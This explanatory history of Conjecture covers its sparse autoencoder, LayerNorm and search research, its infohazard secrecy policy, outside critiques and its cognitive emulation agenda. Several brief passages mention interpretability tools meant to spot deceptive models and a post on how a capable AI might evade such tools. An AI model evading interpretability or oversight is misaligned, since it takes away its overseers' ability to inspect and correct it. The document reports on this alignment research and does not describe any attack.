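Two papers applied the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), supervised by Sharkey, studied EleutherAI's Pythia models. In an automatic test, the learned features were easier to interpret than directions found by other methods. Three of the five authors gave EleutherAI as an affiliation, and EleutherAI's page for the paper lists it among its own work. The method, which Conjecture had developed with closed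 code, had therefore reached EleutherAI within a year.

Bricken led the other paper, at Anthropic. His team studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion data points, about 500 times as many as Conjecture had collected for its 31-million-parameter model. Their largest dictionary had about 131,000 entries.

Conjecture's influence on the two papers is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues had a direct link to Conjecture through Sharkey. Bricken had commented on a draft of Conjecture's report, but he had already worked on sparse features in autoencoders. His team described the earlier reports as independent investigations prompted by Anthropic's own research on superposition. Sharkey thought Conjecture's report had probably sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months.

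Sharkey also argued that the two papers partly justified Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, scrappy results, which critics thought had set the bar too low. He was right about the toy data result, since other teams could use it straight away. But the language model results misled readers, and one more round of training would have corrected them.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

Sparse autoencoders became one of the largest areas of interpretability. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work on them full time. The names it lists include EleutherAI's Leo Gao, who later went to OpenAI. Researchers hope to split a model's activations into basic parts and use them to spot deception and other misbehaviour. They have had some successes. For instance, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the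 feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled malicious behaviour.

The page also lists several critiques of sparse autoencoders. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that simple linear classifiers did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and gave the method lower priority. Researchers at EleutherAI found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different features, which challenges the assumption that there is only one correct dictionary.

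*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raises an even more basic doubt. It compared autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with autoencoders trained on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Across model sizes and layers, an automatic test rated the features from both as similarly interpretable, and other common measures of quality were also broadly similar. Some of what makes a feature readable must therefore come from the text passing through the network rather than from anything the network has learned. Millidge and Black's word lists had passed the corresponding check, since random matrices gave no themes.

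A readable feature may also have little to do with how the model works. In an experiment on toy models like Anthropic's, an entry's similarity to a true feature only partly predicted whether changing the entry had the expected effect, with a correlation of 0.66. In another forum report, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 board features in a model trained on the game Othello.

Sharkey had described similar problems in his review. He thought the features were probably too fine-grained and not the ones that matter most to the network's computation. The method also does not show how features interact, and it handles attention heads poorly. He has since turned to decomposing weights. Sparse autoencoders are still common in 2026, often as a baseline for newer methods, as in Shafran and colleagues' steering tests.

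### Normalisation, search and the statistics of GPT-2

Conjecture's three smaller posts from the same weeks covered very different subjects, and none of them used an EleutherAI model.

| Post | Date | Models studied | Material from EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Searching for Search* | 28 November 2022 | None | None |
| *Re-Examining LayerNorm* | Around 1 December 2022 | Very small networks | None |
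| *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* | 4 January 2023 | GPT-2 family | Text from the Pile |

In *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, Eric Winsor asked what LayerNorm can compute. Most researchers treated it as a technical step that keeps training stable. Winsor reduced it to its nonlinear core, which rescales a vector to a length of almost exactly 1:

$$u(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+\epsilon}},$$

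where $\epsilon$ is a very small number that prevents division by zero. Combined with the linear steps around it, this function can do two useful things.

One is stretching. Suppose the first coordinate stands for temperature, with a moderately warm point at (0.5, 0.87) and a moderately cold one at (−0.5, 0.87). If a linear step multiplies that coordinate by 5 before the rescaling, the points end up at (0.94, 0.33) and (−0.94, 0.33). Both are now close to the extremes, so the network has nearly sorted the temperatures into hot and cold.

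The other is folding. Adding 2 to the first coordinate before rescaling sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), while (0, 1) goes to (0.89, 0.45). Very hot and very cold now have the same representation, and a normal temperature has a different one.

To test whether networks learn to use these operations, Winsor trained small ones with no other nonlinear step. One learned to separate two classes arranged in a spiral. Another had to classify points on a sphere divided into eight parts, with neighbouring parts in opposite classes, and it folded the sphere until a flat cut could almost separate the two classes. The post, which came with a public interactive notebook, demonstrates what LayerNorm can do, but Winsor did not test a language model and left the link to large models for later posts.

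In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) asked whether transformers learn to search, meaning to consider possible answers and narrow them down to one that meets some goal. Many alignment researchers worry about a model that does this internally, because its goal might differ from the one its developers intended. The post contains no experiment; NicholasKees and janus first wanted to work out what one should look for.

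They measured search by how much it narrows the options, so picking one solution out of $2^N$ counts as $N$ bits of optimisation. A program can find that solution by checking candidates one at a time, but people rarely search like that. Someone planning a long trip starts from constraints that apply to almost any plan, such as having to book a flight and get to the airport. A chess master sees groups of pieces as single units, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. If a network searches in these ways, researchers who look inside it for a list of candidate moves may not find one.

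The design of transformers limits the kinds of search they can do. Information passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model can take only a limited number of steps before it must produce a token. A layer also cannot call itself again, so the network would have to learn a repeated step separately in each layer that needs it. A commenter pointed out that a model can get around both limits by searching across tokens, for example by writing out the possible chess moves and then assessing each one. Models that write out long chains of reasoning now routinely search this way, so some of their search takes place in text that people can read.

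The authors suggested training transformers on mazes or chess. A former colleague took up the idea in *Understanding Search in Transformers*, a project on small models trained on spatial tasks. A later essay, *Searching for Searching for Search*, concluded that the idea is so conceptually difficult that it may not be worth pursuing.

Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) came closest to the new method's ideal. It reported simple statistics about the GPT-2 models, collected without a theory to test. Both the weights and the values in the residual stream appeared to follow a bell curve. But a few entries of the residual stream had extreme values, and they were the same entries across tokens and layers. Setting them to zero made the model's predictions much worse. The researchers did not know why these outliers existed.

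They also found that the matrices that write to the residual stream grow from layer to layer, while those that read from it stay about the same size after the first few layers. The growth was much stronger in the small and medium models than in the two larger ones.

The singular values of the weight matrices followed a power law, in which each doubling of the rank divides the value by roughly the same factor. A matrix of independent random numbers with the same histogram would not produce this pattern, so much of what the model has learned must be in how the weights are arranged. The researchers found another power law in how often tokens occur together in 100,000 passages from the Pile, and suggested that the network copies the statistical structure of its training text.

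Several commenters disputed the bell curves because they thought the tails were too heavy, and the post included no formal test. One found that exponential curves fit the published charts better. Another pointed out that earlier research on compressing language models had found outliers to be essential in models with more than 2.7 billion parameters. When a reader asked for the code, an author replied that it was too closely tied to Conjecture's internal systems to be worth separating.

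In February 2023 the company published a sequel, *Basic facts about language models during training*, this time using EleutherAI's Pythia models. EleutherAI had saved these models at many points during training, so researchers could watch the weights change, whereas OpenAI had released only the finished GPT-2 models. The authors promised to release their code and all their charts. They now found that the weights did not match any standard distribution. One of Pythia's designers commented that the finding was surprising, but that this was exactly the kind of research the models were for.

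## Secrecy by default in place of open release

Conjecture could study Pythia because EleutherAI had published it. Conjecture's founders, however, wrote in their April 2022 announcement that they would disclose nothing by default and would review all work internally before sharing it. They were concerned about infohazards, meaning information whose spread could do harm. They still planned to post regularly on the Alignment Forum. Leahy explained in the comments that the company would not release its models except case by case, after consulting alignment researchers elsewhere.

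### Why Leahy changed the default

Readers immediately asked whether Leahy had changed his mind about openness. He replied that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything, and that its members had weighed the benefits and risks of each release. He conceded that Conjecture's rule was something of a change.

Conjecture chose secrecy partly because of its founders' experience at EleutherAI, which had run into trouble with infohazards because a community that anyone can join has few ways to contain a risky idea. Leahy thought EleutherAI's members had done "an astoundingly good job" of not promoting every discovery, but that there were obvious limits to what they could keep secret.

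He also pointed out that researchers can publish a withheld result later but cannot undo a publication. He wrote that the default was meant to make people share things intentionally, not to make publishing as hard as possible.

Alignment research itself was another source of risk. Leahy thought that serious work on aligning present-day models was almost certain to turn up ways of making them more capable. A model is less useful when it does not reliably do what people want, so progress on alignment can make it more useful. RLHF, for example, came out of alignment research and became a standard step in building commercial chatbots.

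In adamShimi's question thread, Leahy still defended EleutherAI's open weights. He repeated the argument that the danger came from knowing that large models work, which was already public, so the weights of one more model revealed little. The same argument supports keeping new ideas secret, because a new idea might reveal a lot. But it does not explain why Conjecture also stopped releasing weights. Leahy's only reason for that was a general one, that he wanted to decide each case deliberately.

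Anonymous critics questioned in June 2023 whether Leahy's views on releasing models were consistent. As a student in 2019, he had published the training code for his copy of GPT-2 and planned to release the largest model too, until others persuaded him to wait. He released it a week after OpenAI released its own. In 2021 he argued that publishing large language models would help alignment, but a year later he was running a company that, by default, did not publish them. The critics doubted that his new position would last.

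Alignment researchers benefit from talking to one another, and Ethan Perez worried that a separate organisation that disclosed nothing by default would make this harder. Leahy answered that he wanted close contact with other organisations and was already arranging it. Such contact needed rules about who could be told what, and the company was writing them.

### The rules of July 2022

Conjecture posted its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on 29 July 2022. It wanted outsiders to hold it to the policy, and it hoped that organisations with similar rules could speak to each other more freely. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and EleutherAI's Leo Gao gave feedback on the draft.

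The idea and the dispute over its name both predated Conjecture's post. *information hazards*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, includes Vanessa Kosoy's 2020 call for an AI infohazard policy. It also includes a post, published two weeks before Conjecture's, in which Yudkowsky objected to using "infohazard" for information that endangers everyone, because the word can also mean information that harms whoever hears it. Some later writers use "exfohazard" instead.

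The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, not information that is merely embarrassing. Its examples are code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster. It also covers the fact that Conjecture uses, or would like to use, a published technique for faster training, because disclosing this would draw attention to the technique.

The case for keeping secrets from colleagues rests on a short calculation. If each of $n$ people keeps the company's secrets with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that nobody leaks is

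$$p^n.$$

The chance that 30 people all keep a secret is 74 percent if each is 99 percent reliable, 21 percent at 95 percent and 4 percent at 90 percent. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak, which fits the 21 and 4 percent figures better than the 74 percent one. For a project of three people who are each 95 percent reliable, the chance is 86 percent. On a public server with 1,000 members, it would be only 37 percent even if each member were 99.9 percent reliable.

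Every project gets one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it up |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list, who may include outsiders | To private: every project member and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Stated groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and Redwood | To public: every project member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
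| Public | Anyone | Nothing |

Anything posted in a public forum, including the open channels of EleutherAI's Discord server, counted as public. The company preferred to make few things private, because a group's boundaries are vague.

The levels apply to whole projects or code repositories where possible, since single ideas are hard to track. This hides more than necessary but gives staff fewer secrets to remember. Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. People on a secret project may generally tell others that they work on one, but nothing else. Ideally, their colleagues do not know how many secret projects exist. By default, staff discuss secret and private work aloud rather than in writing.

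One person, the infohazard coordinator, had access to everything. Leahy held this role, with Alfour, Black and Shimi next in line. He and each project's leader chose its secrecy level at the start. Any new project that could conceivably lead to more capable AI was supposed to begin as secret. Anyone could ask for secrecy, and Leahy had to justify a refusal.

The company expected the rules to be hard on its staff, who were mostly young immigrants, socialized largely with colleagues, and liked to talk about their projects. The policy's advisory notes suggest giving everyone some work that isn't secret, or letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a project. They also warn against bragging to romantic partners. The policy was a big change for people used to doing research on a public chat server.

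### An imagined result

Suppose a Conjecture researcher works on a public project about how weights change during training. She finds that networks train 20% faster when their starting weights follow a pattern found in trained models.

She should treat the new result as dangerous until she has spoken to the project leader or Leahy. They can leave the original project public and start a secret one for the new result. They settle what the secret covers, where it is written down, who knows it and who needs to know. They then move her notes and code to a folder that only people on the secret project's access list can open. They might agree that she can still tell people she studies weights during training.

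Next she wants an engineer to test the method on a larger model. She raises this with the project leader, and everyone on the list can object. If anyone does, Leahy decides. He can also veto the engineer when nobody objects, but he is supposed to do so only if he knows something the others do not.

Under Conjecture's default of secrecy, if a researcher meets a stranger at a gathering of alignment researchers who describes the same idea she is working on, she may listen and find out how far he has got. She may not discuss her own work, even if she will never see him again.

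If she lets the idea slip, she should tell the project leader and Leahy before she goes back to the people who heard it. They then decide together what to say. The company treats mistakes leniently and promises that nobody will lose their job for raising a concern in good faith, except in an egregious case. If she leaks the idea on purpose, the company dismisses her immediately. Leahy judges whether the leak was deliberate and must explain his reasoning to the others who know the secret. If Leahy is the suspect, Alfour judges, possibly with outside reviewers.

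If the speed-up disappears in larger models and she wants to publish, the rules provide no direct step from secret to public. First, everyone on the project and Leahy must agree to make the work private. Then the project members must agree to make it public, and trusted outsiders must approve by a strong majority. The company listed Yudkowsky, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of possible reviewers, but it was still asking people whether they would do it.

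### One person with every secret

When Leahy and colleagues posted the policy on LessWrong, a commenter from Lightcone, whose offices some of Conjecture's staff used that year, called it thoughtful but feared it would slow the company down. The commenter argued that deciding by consensus is slow and that outside reviewers can take months over something that should take days. The commenter wanted reviewers to promise an answer within a month, and Leahy to give his view on any change of level within five working days.

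Another reader noticed that a secret becomes harder to open up as more people learn it. The calculation behind the policy applies here too. If each member has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a change, the chance that all of them agree is 73 percent for three members and 35 percent for ten.

The Lightcone commenter also thought the arrangement would be bad for Leahy. As the only person who knew every project, he would have nobody to discuss the whole strategy with, so the commenter thought at least two people should know everything. The critics of 2023 were more concerned about the staff. They argued that employees who don't know what their company is working on can't tell whether it is adding to the risks from AI, and can't give their chief executive useful criticism. The critics were unsure how serious this was in practice.

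Under the rules, Leahy can keep a colleague off a project, but he cannot publish its results without the consent of its members and the outside reviewers. This limits his power in principle, but the critics pointed out that Leahy, as chief executive, or a majority of the owners could overturn the whole policy, and the founders held most of the votes.

The text has changed. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), apparently a later version, still carries the date July 2022, but it sets out the line of succession mostly by job title and no longer suggests any outside reviewers by name. Outsiders must still approve private work before it becomes public, but readers cannot tell who they are or whether the company ever recruited them. These reviewers were the only check on publication independent of the company's own staff.

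Another objection was that the policy covers how to keep information secret but gives little guidance on what should be secret. Apart from the examples about faster training, it leaves that decision to project leaders and the coordinator. Outsiders also cannot judge work that is kept from them, and Ben Pace's main advice to the team in 2022 had been to publish its ideas so that he and others could evaluate them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the policy might do more harm by worsening communication inside the company than the leaks it prevented would have done.

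Conjecture's policy acknowledges that researchers work better when they can ask many people for advice, and that most ideas are useful only if people share them. The company argued that written rules reduce friction, because without them anyone who wants to keep something quiet has to negotiate each time and may seem unfriendly. This is a sensible point, but it supports clear rules more than such strict ones.

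Leahy and colleagues reported that by November 2022 many people and organisations had praised Conjecture's policy, but none had publicly committed to a similar one and only one had done so privately. They did not report how many of their own projects were secret or whether any had changed secrecy level. In April 2023 Tamsin Leake, founder of the small alignment group Orthogonal, described Conjecture's document as a "sensible precedent" for sharing information internally.

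Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute already kept much of its research private by default. Anthropic weighed each release's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, with a formal review for difficult cases. Conjecture's secrecy could achieve less because other organisations did not copy it. A small company can keep its own discoveries from spreading but cannot stop larger ones from making them too, and Leahy and colleagues saw no sign that releases of more capable models were slowing.

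### What the company published

Despite the default, Conjecture published a good deal of research in its first year.

| Work | Date | Code and other material |
|---|---|---|
| *Simulators* | September 2022 | Essay only |
| Polytope lens | September 2022, as a paper in November | Post and paper |
| Singular value decomposition of weights | November 2022 | Code, an interactive notebook and GPT-3's answers |
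| *Searching for Search* | November 2022 | Essay only |
| *Re-Examining LayerNorm* | December 2022 | An interactive notebook |
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022, with an update in 2023 | Code kept proprietary |
| *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* | January 2023 | Code withheld as too closely tied to internal systems |
| *Basic facts about language models during training* | February 2023 | Code and all charts promised in a public repository |

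The company also published essays on epistemology, a post on how a capable AI might evade interpretability tools, and its infohazard policy. There is no sign that it released a language model, so on models it broke completely with EleutherAI's practice of open release. Whether it released code varied by project.

The unpublished code is not good evidence that the company was hiding dangerous ideas. The reason given for withholding the January 2023 post's code was ordinary. Outsiders soon rebuilt the sparse autoencoders from the report, so withholding the autoencoder code delayed them but did not keep the idea secret.

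In November 2022, the founders announced that they would publish faster while keeping infohazards within the policy's limits. They could do both because a project that started as public needed no outside vote. In April, Leahy had planned to ask outside researchers about each piece of work before publishing it. The July rules required this only for work that began as secret or private. This made quick posts easier, but it also meant that the first decision about a project's level mattered most, and people inside the company made it.

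Two posts from 2023 show how much depended on that judgement. *Basic facts about language models during training* describes how weights change and suggests that the usual bell curve may not be the best distribution of starting weights for learning from text. In the comments, readers discussed whether the starting weights of future models could be drawn from the distribution that trained models reach. Conjecture followed up with *Addendum*, which reports some progress on the question but no simple formula for the distribution.

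Better starting weights could make networks train faster, and the policy presumes that theories leading to faster training are infohazards. Sharing the idea did not necessarily break the rules, because staff may speak freely about an idea if it helps alignment and has only a very small chance of making AI more capable. The authors may well have thought this one qualified, especially without a formula. But another coordinator could have applied the same rules and kept the work secret.

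### Open models and open interpretability since 2023

EleutherAI kept releasing models and published more of the material behind them. *Pythia* (2023) describes 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI released 154 snapshots of each model from different points in training, along with the code, the training data, and tools to reconstruct the exact order in which the data was used.

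*PolyPythias* (2025) extends the suite with 45 new training runs, nine for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size began from different random starting points, and the team released about 7,000 further snapshots. Other researchers can use these to check whether a finding about one model is due to chance in how its training began.

Some forum writers have instead argued for more secrecy. In December 2023 Thane Ruthenis urged people not to share information that would be dangerous if other people's views of AI risk were right. Another writer argued that almost any idea about AI could be dangerous, because far more people work on making AI capable than on aligning it. That writer wanted to keep such ideas in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers.

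Most interpretability researchers have not followed this advice. Major conferences now publish methods close to Conjecture's. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, for example, appeared at ICML in 2026. Lee Sharkey, who worked under the policy in 2022, has since published openly on splitting weights into components. Publishing sparse autoencoders also let other teams find the method's weaknesses. A company that kept it secret might have trusted it for longer.

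These are good reasons to publish tools for analysing models. Making such tools more efficient does not by itself make training faster, so the tools would not be presumed infohazards under Conjecture's policy either. The case for secrecy is stronger for results like the one about starting weights, because explaining how models learn may also suggest a way to train them faster.

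## How the first agenda was judged and replaced

Conjecture's founders gave the first overall verdict on the company's work. In a November 2022 retrospective, Leahy and colleagues wrote that most of their efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They reported that they had found no new method that made neural networks more interpretable, and had solved neither inner alignment nor outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Their contacts with other organisations had also not slowed the growth of AI capabilities relative to safety.

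The founders expected AGI soon, so they thought alignment research had to move much faster than ordinary science. They judged their work by whether it had made a catastrophe less likely, not by how it compared with that of other young research groups, and they wanted results of the "woah, that really works" kind.

Even Conjecture's successes counted for little by this standard. Good infrastructure only helped other work. Conjecture had also become the fiscal sponsor, or formal financial host, of ARENA and a London cohort of SERI MATS, two programmes that train alignment researchers. The founders called this a bright spot, but not direct progress. They considered the polytope paper of negligible practical use and faulted it for dealing with conceptual problems rather than technical ones. They made the same criticism of a post on how a capable AI might evade interpretability tools.

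Probably no alignment group would have passed this test in 2022, so the verdict doesn't show that Conjecture had done worse than others. It also came too early to account for the company's report on sparse autoencoders, which was published three weeks later and became its most influential interpretability research.

Ben Pace was glad that the founders distinguished between publishing things they liked and making progress on alignment. He put the company at about the 88th percentile of his expectations. But he thought its attempts at coordination had been misguided, because they seemed designed to make everyone feel comfortable. He wanted researchers to be able to tell one another frankly that their work might end civilisation, and would not give that up for cooperation.

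Neel Nanda agreed with the founders that Conjecture had not reached the hard core of alignment, and thought their account mixed fixable mistakes with deeper difficulties. He disagreed with Pace about frankness, saying it can destroy cooperation that would benefit everyone. His example was Leah Garcés, an animal welfare campaigner who works with chicken farmers to reduce factory farming. He imagined that she does not always tell them exactly what she thinks.

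The founders had at first dismissed coordination as intractable. By November they had found other laboratories more eager to coordinate than expected, and they hoped that public debates about specific disagreements would change what people worked on. According to Conjecture's website, Gabriel Alfour and Paul Christiano had one such discussion on 11 December 2022. The company published the transcript in February 2024.

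### The critique of June 2023

The anonymous critics of June 2023 were a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They first wrote that all of Conjecture's research combined would at best meet the standard of a workshop paper, a short publication that needs less novelty than a full conference paper. Within days they revised this to say that it would fall short of that standard.

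They complained that Conjecture's researchers left assumptions unstated in their posts, did not say how confident they were, and often reported only isolated observations that nobody had tested in other settings. They wrote that the evidence, where there was any, "appears to be cherry picked". They preferred two pieces of work from Redwood Research. One traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence. The other, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation of a network by replacing whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the network behaves the same.

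The charge of cherry-picking is only partly fair. The polytope team did not report how many clusters had a single meaning, but it did publish a test that favoured the rival view, which a team cherry-picking its evidence would have left out. For one post, Beren Millidge and Sid Black labelled 960 directions by hand to avoid relying on selected examples. The critics discussed neither that post nor the sparse autoencoder report in any detail. They chose *Simulators*, the polytope paper and the infohazard policy as representative, and all three date from before the company changed its methods.

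The critics also seem to have misread *Simulators*. They say it ends by suggesting that an AI that adopts the persona of a superintelligence will simply be superintelligent. A commenter objected that the essay makes no such claim. Janus had said that a character can be only as skilled as the underlying model allows.

One commenter who had known some of the founders in EleutherAI's early days shared some of the frustration. They thought only a few posts, including the polytope paper and the post on evading interpretability tools, had reached the expected quality and novelty. Both came out before Conjecture began publishing faster. The commenter asked for more rigour in future.

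The critics objected that Conjecture had grown to at least 22 people before it had promising results. Start-ups usually stay small until they have a product that customers want, because a large team takes more managing and its members defend their existing projects. Alignment research gives weaker feedback than sales do, so the critics thought it was even harder to know when to expand. One reader replied that a company planning to stay slightly behind the state of the art needs a lot of engineers. Another thought Conjecture needed more staff and money.

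Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and would not answer it line by line. They agreed that their research output had been weak, but pointed out that they had already said so, and objected that the critics were judging strategies the company had dropped. They asked the critics to rewrite the draft as questions, repeated their offer to debate in public, and proposed that every AI organisation answer a questionnaire about its plans and beliefs. They also thought the critics had picked the wrong target. In their view, a few companies were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and anyone worried about a race should push for a ban.

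The critics softened some of their wording but declined the debate and the rewrite. They said they could hardly assess Conjecture's new direction when the company had published so little about it. This was a reasonable answer, and the difficulty they described is one drawback of secrecy by default.

### Can early output count against a search for rare successes?

A defender of the company argued in the comments that the critics had misunderstood its strategy, which was to try many ideas in the hope that one would prove very important. Such a search produces little until it succeeds, the defender said, so criticising its early output pushes researchers towards small, safe projects and turns alignment into "academia 2.0".

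Rohin Shah asked how anyone was then supposed to make funding decisions. Funders are not obliged to pay just anyone who claims to be looking for rare successes. They need some reason to expect that this team will find one.

The defender replied that one should judge the process that produces the results. He compared Conjecture with the theory team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), which a cynic could also accuse of having achieved little. The critics answered that Christiano had produced important results before he founded ARC, and that his theory team had three people, about a tenth as many as Conjecture. The defender thought only about eight people had worked on Conjecture's public research, which would make that group two to four times the size of ARC's theory team.

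A small calculation shows how much early failures can tell a funder. Suppose each project at a good laboratory has a 10 percent chance of a major success, each project at a poor one has a 2 percent chance, and the funder at first considers a laboratory equally likely to be either. After five failures, the probability that it is a good one is

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.9^5+0.98^5}\approx 0.40.$$

This is not much lower than the original 50 percent, but after 20 failures it would be 15 percent. Conjecture had finished only a few large projects by June 2023, so the defender was right that a lack of major discoveries proved little.

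But this argument does not excuse weak evidence. A failed project can still include proper controls, and the critics said rigorous negative results would have impressed them, because such results save other researchers from dead ends.

Conjecture also arguably had some successes. The defender said its posts on singular value decomposition and sparse autoencoders had taken little effort and had led several independent researchers he knew to change direction. The critics counted this in the company's favour but wanted to weigh it against the cost of its other projects. The autoencoder report was a modest success, since Lee Sharkey estimated that it sped up later research by at most four months.

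### Too much polish or too little rigour

The founders attributed the weak results to spending too long on polish and on making their research legible. The critics instead attributed them to the company publishing too readily, and found many of the posts hard to understand and evaluate.

Both can be right, since polishing a paper does not strengthen its evidence. The polytope paper went through a lot of feedback but still did not explain the odd behaviour of the untrained network used for comparison. Explaining it would probably have improved the paper more than another round of comments. The founders had also been trying to make their work understandable to funders, who need to know why a project matters, while researchers need to know which result would have proved the hypothesis wrong.

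Publishing faster solved the problem the founders had identified, but not the one the critics had identified. The post on singular value decomposition lacked an easy control, which was to measure GPT-3's score on word lists from random matrices. The first sparse autoencoder report's conclusions about language models were shaky because its autoencoders had not trained for long enough. But the defender argued that early publication lets outsiders engage with and criticise work sooner, and other teams did quickly reproduce the autoencoder results on toy data.

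The critics recommended that Conjecture internally review each post's rigour before publication and use a standard checklist for reproducible machine-learning research. Such a review could have caught the missing control in a day or two, without Conjecture going back to polishing posts for months. Conjecture already reviewed its work before publication, but for dangerous information rather than rigour.

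### Cognitive emulation

In November 2022 the founders said they were drafting a new agenda that would combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools. On 25 February 2023 Conjecture announced its new main direction in *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal*. In a review of the company's first two years, Leahy later dated the earliest ideas for it to the late summer of 2022, before the polytope paper came out, so the search for a replacement had begun before the first agenda produced its main results.

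Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, aims to produce AI systems whose abilities have known limits. Such a system would have to reason in ways people can follow, so that its developers could predict what it can and cannot do, but it would not have to share human values. For example, Conjecture wanted a chess program to play well for the same reasons people do.

The proposal uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. This includes most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. The model for this was Rust, a programming language that normally prevents certain memory errors. Programmers who need to bypass the checks must mark that part of the code as "unsafe", so others know where to look for those errors.

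A CoEm system would emulate the logical steps of human reasoning without simulating neurons or scanning a brain. If one step is to compare two plans, either a neural network or ordinary code can do it, provided the comparison has the same effect and nothing else happens unnoticed in the background. A simulated brain would be a black box that people trust because they trust the copying process, whereas a CoEm system is supposed to be understandable in itself.

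Conjecture also wanted to keep these systems at roughly human levels of ability, because laws and institutions are designed for people with human limits. As a test, it suggested that CoEm systems should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves. The systems would also be easy to redirect from one task to another, as people are when they change jobs, and would mostly lack emotions and desires of their own. A careful user could then use them on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence, but the proposal offers no protection against a malicious user.

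Conjecture did not claim to have invented these ideas, and credited Chris Olah, Christiano and others with similar ones. It admitted that its plan would be a slower route to AGI, and illustrated this by comparing Deep Blue, a chess program that took a lot of specialised human work, with AlphaZero, which is simpler in some ways and far stronger. The comparison also shows a difficulty for the plan, because Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions. Even a program that people build by hand need not choose its moves the way a human would.

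### Why not go on interpreting existing models

Interpretability still had a place in the proposal, which said that researchers could learn a great deal from existing systems and should do so before anyone built more capable ones. It objected to developers training a black box first and trying to find out what it can do afterwards. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. If training adds abilities faster than researchers can explain them, researchers will never catch up, and the founders had already said they needed to move much faster than ordinary science.

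The company's position then hardened. In February 2024, Leahy listed interpretability and simulators among the approaches it had tried before arriving at CoEm after "many months of dead ends". In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour wrote in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and a Humanist Future of AI* that nobody can know everything a pretrained model contains, and that reverse engineering "seems hopeless".

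That conclusion goes further than Conjecture's own results. Its researchers had shown that polytopes and singular vectors did not fully explain a network, and that sparse autoencoders were promising on toy data. The company changed direction before researchers elsewhere had properly tested sparse autoencoders. Those researchers have since found features that affect a model's behaviour, but also serious weaknesses in the method, so the field is better described as unfinished than as hopeless.

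### Questions from outside

Conjecture withheld most technical details of its CoEm proposal because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. Readers had trouble judging the proposal without them, and several asked for a single concrete experiment. In March 2023, Orpheus16 published a list of questions, *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, with NicholasKees, who had written *Searching for Search* with janus.

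Some of the questions challenged the central idea. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain would know what the child can do now, but not what the child will be able to do at 30. Likewise, understanding a system today may not be enough to predict its abilities after it has learned more. People are also hard to redirect, since one can change a neighbour's incentives but rarely their goals. A commenter added that an AI might write no better than a person but produce long texts in seconds, all day and night, and asked whether that was still within the human range.

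Wei Dai, a regular on the forum, doubted that human institutions offered much of a model, because society has not learned how to build companies whose leaders don't race one another to build powerful AI, even though everyone in them has human abilities.

The most practical question was whether anyone would use a slower method while competitors used black boxes. A former intern addressed this in an account of the company's strategy, which he wrote in summer 2023 and posted in February 2024, after members of Conjecture had commented on a draft. As he understood it, the company did not expect CoEm to win in an open market and was relying on governments to agree on strict international control of AI and stop others from building unsafe systems.

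In *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, posted in April 2023, another reader worried about what would happen if the plan succeeded. Outsiders would have to take the system's safety on trust, much as they do with black-box models. CoEm could also become "just another horse entering the race", because news that a new architecture worked could be enough for others to copy it without the same caution.

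A commenter on the original proposal said it greatly lowered their expectations of Conjecture. They argued that a small organisation contributes most by producing parts that others can use, such as Conjecture's interpretability and simulator work, while CoEm would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Someone else replied that this counted in CoEm's favour, since other researchers neglect ideas that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal.

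Leahy thanked Orpheus16 and NicholasKees and said a post answering the community's questions would follow in the next couple of weeks. Someone later asked in the same thread whether the post was still coming and got no reply.

### The researchers leave

The people behind the first agenda had begun to leave by then. According to the critics, janus, a pseudonym they said two people shared, left in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change to CoEm, and commenters in June 2023 had heard that Millidge had just left too. Sharkey went on to Apollo Research and later Goodfire, and janus turned to the personalities and welfare of chat models.

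These departures support part of the critics' warning about early growth. Conjecture had hired specialists for a programme it dropped within a year. It was still small enough to change direction quickly, but it lost much of the expertise it had built up.

### From a safety proposal to business software

By February 2024 the company had about 20 staff and was, in Leahy's words, "all in on CoEm". He described a more modest version of the idea, in which a system would break a task into simple steps, have a specially trained language model or ordinary software perform each one, and combine the results. The system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but it would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time.

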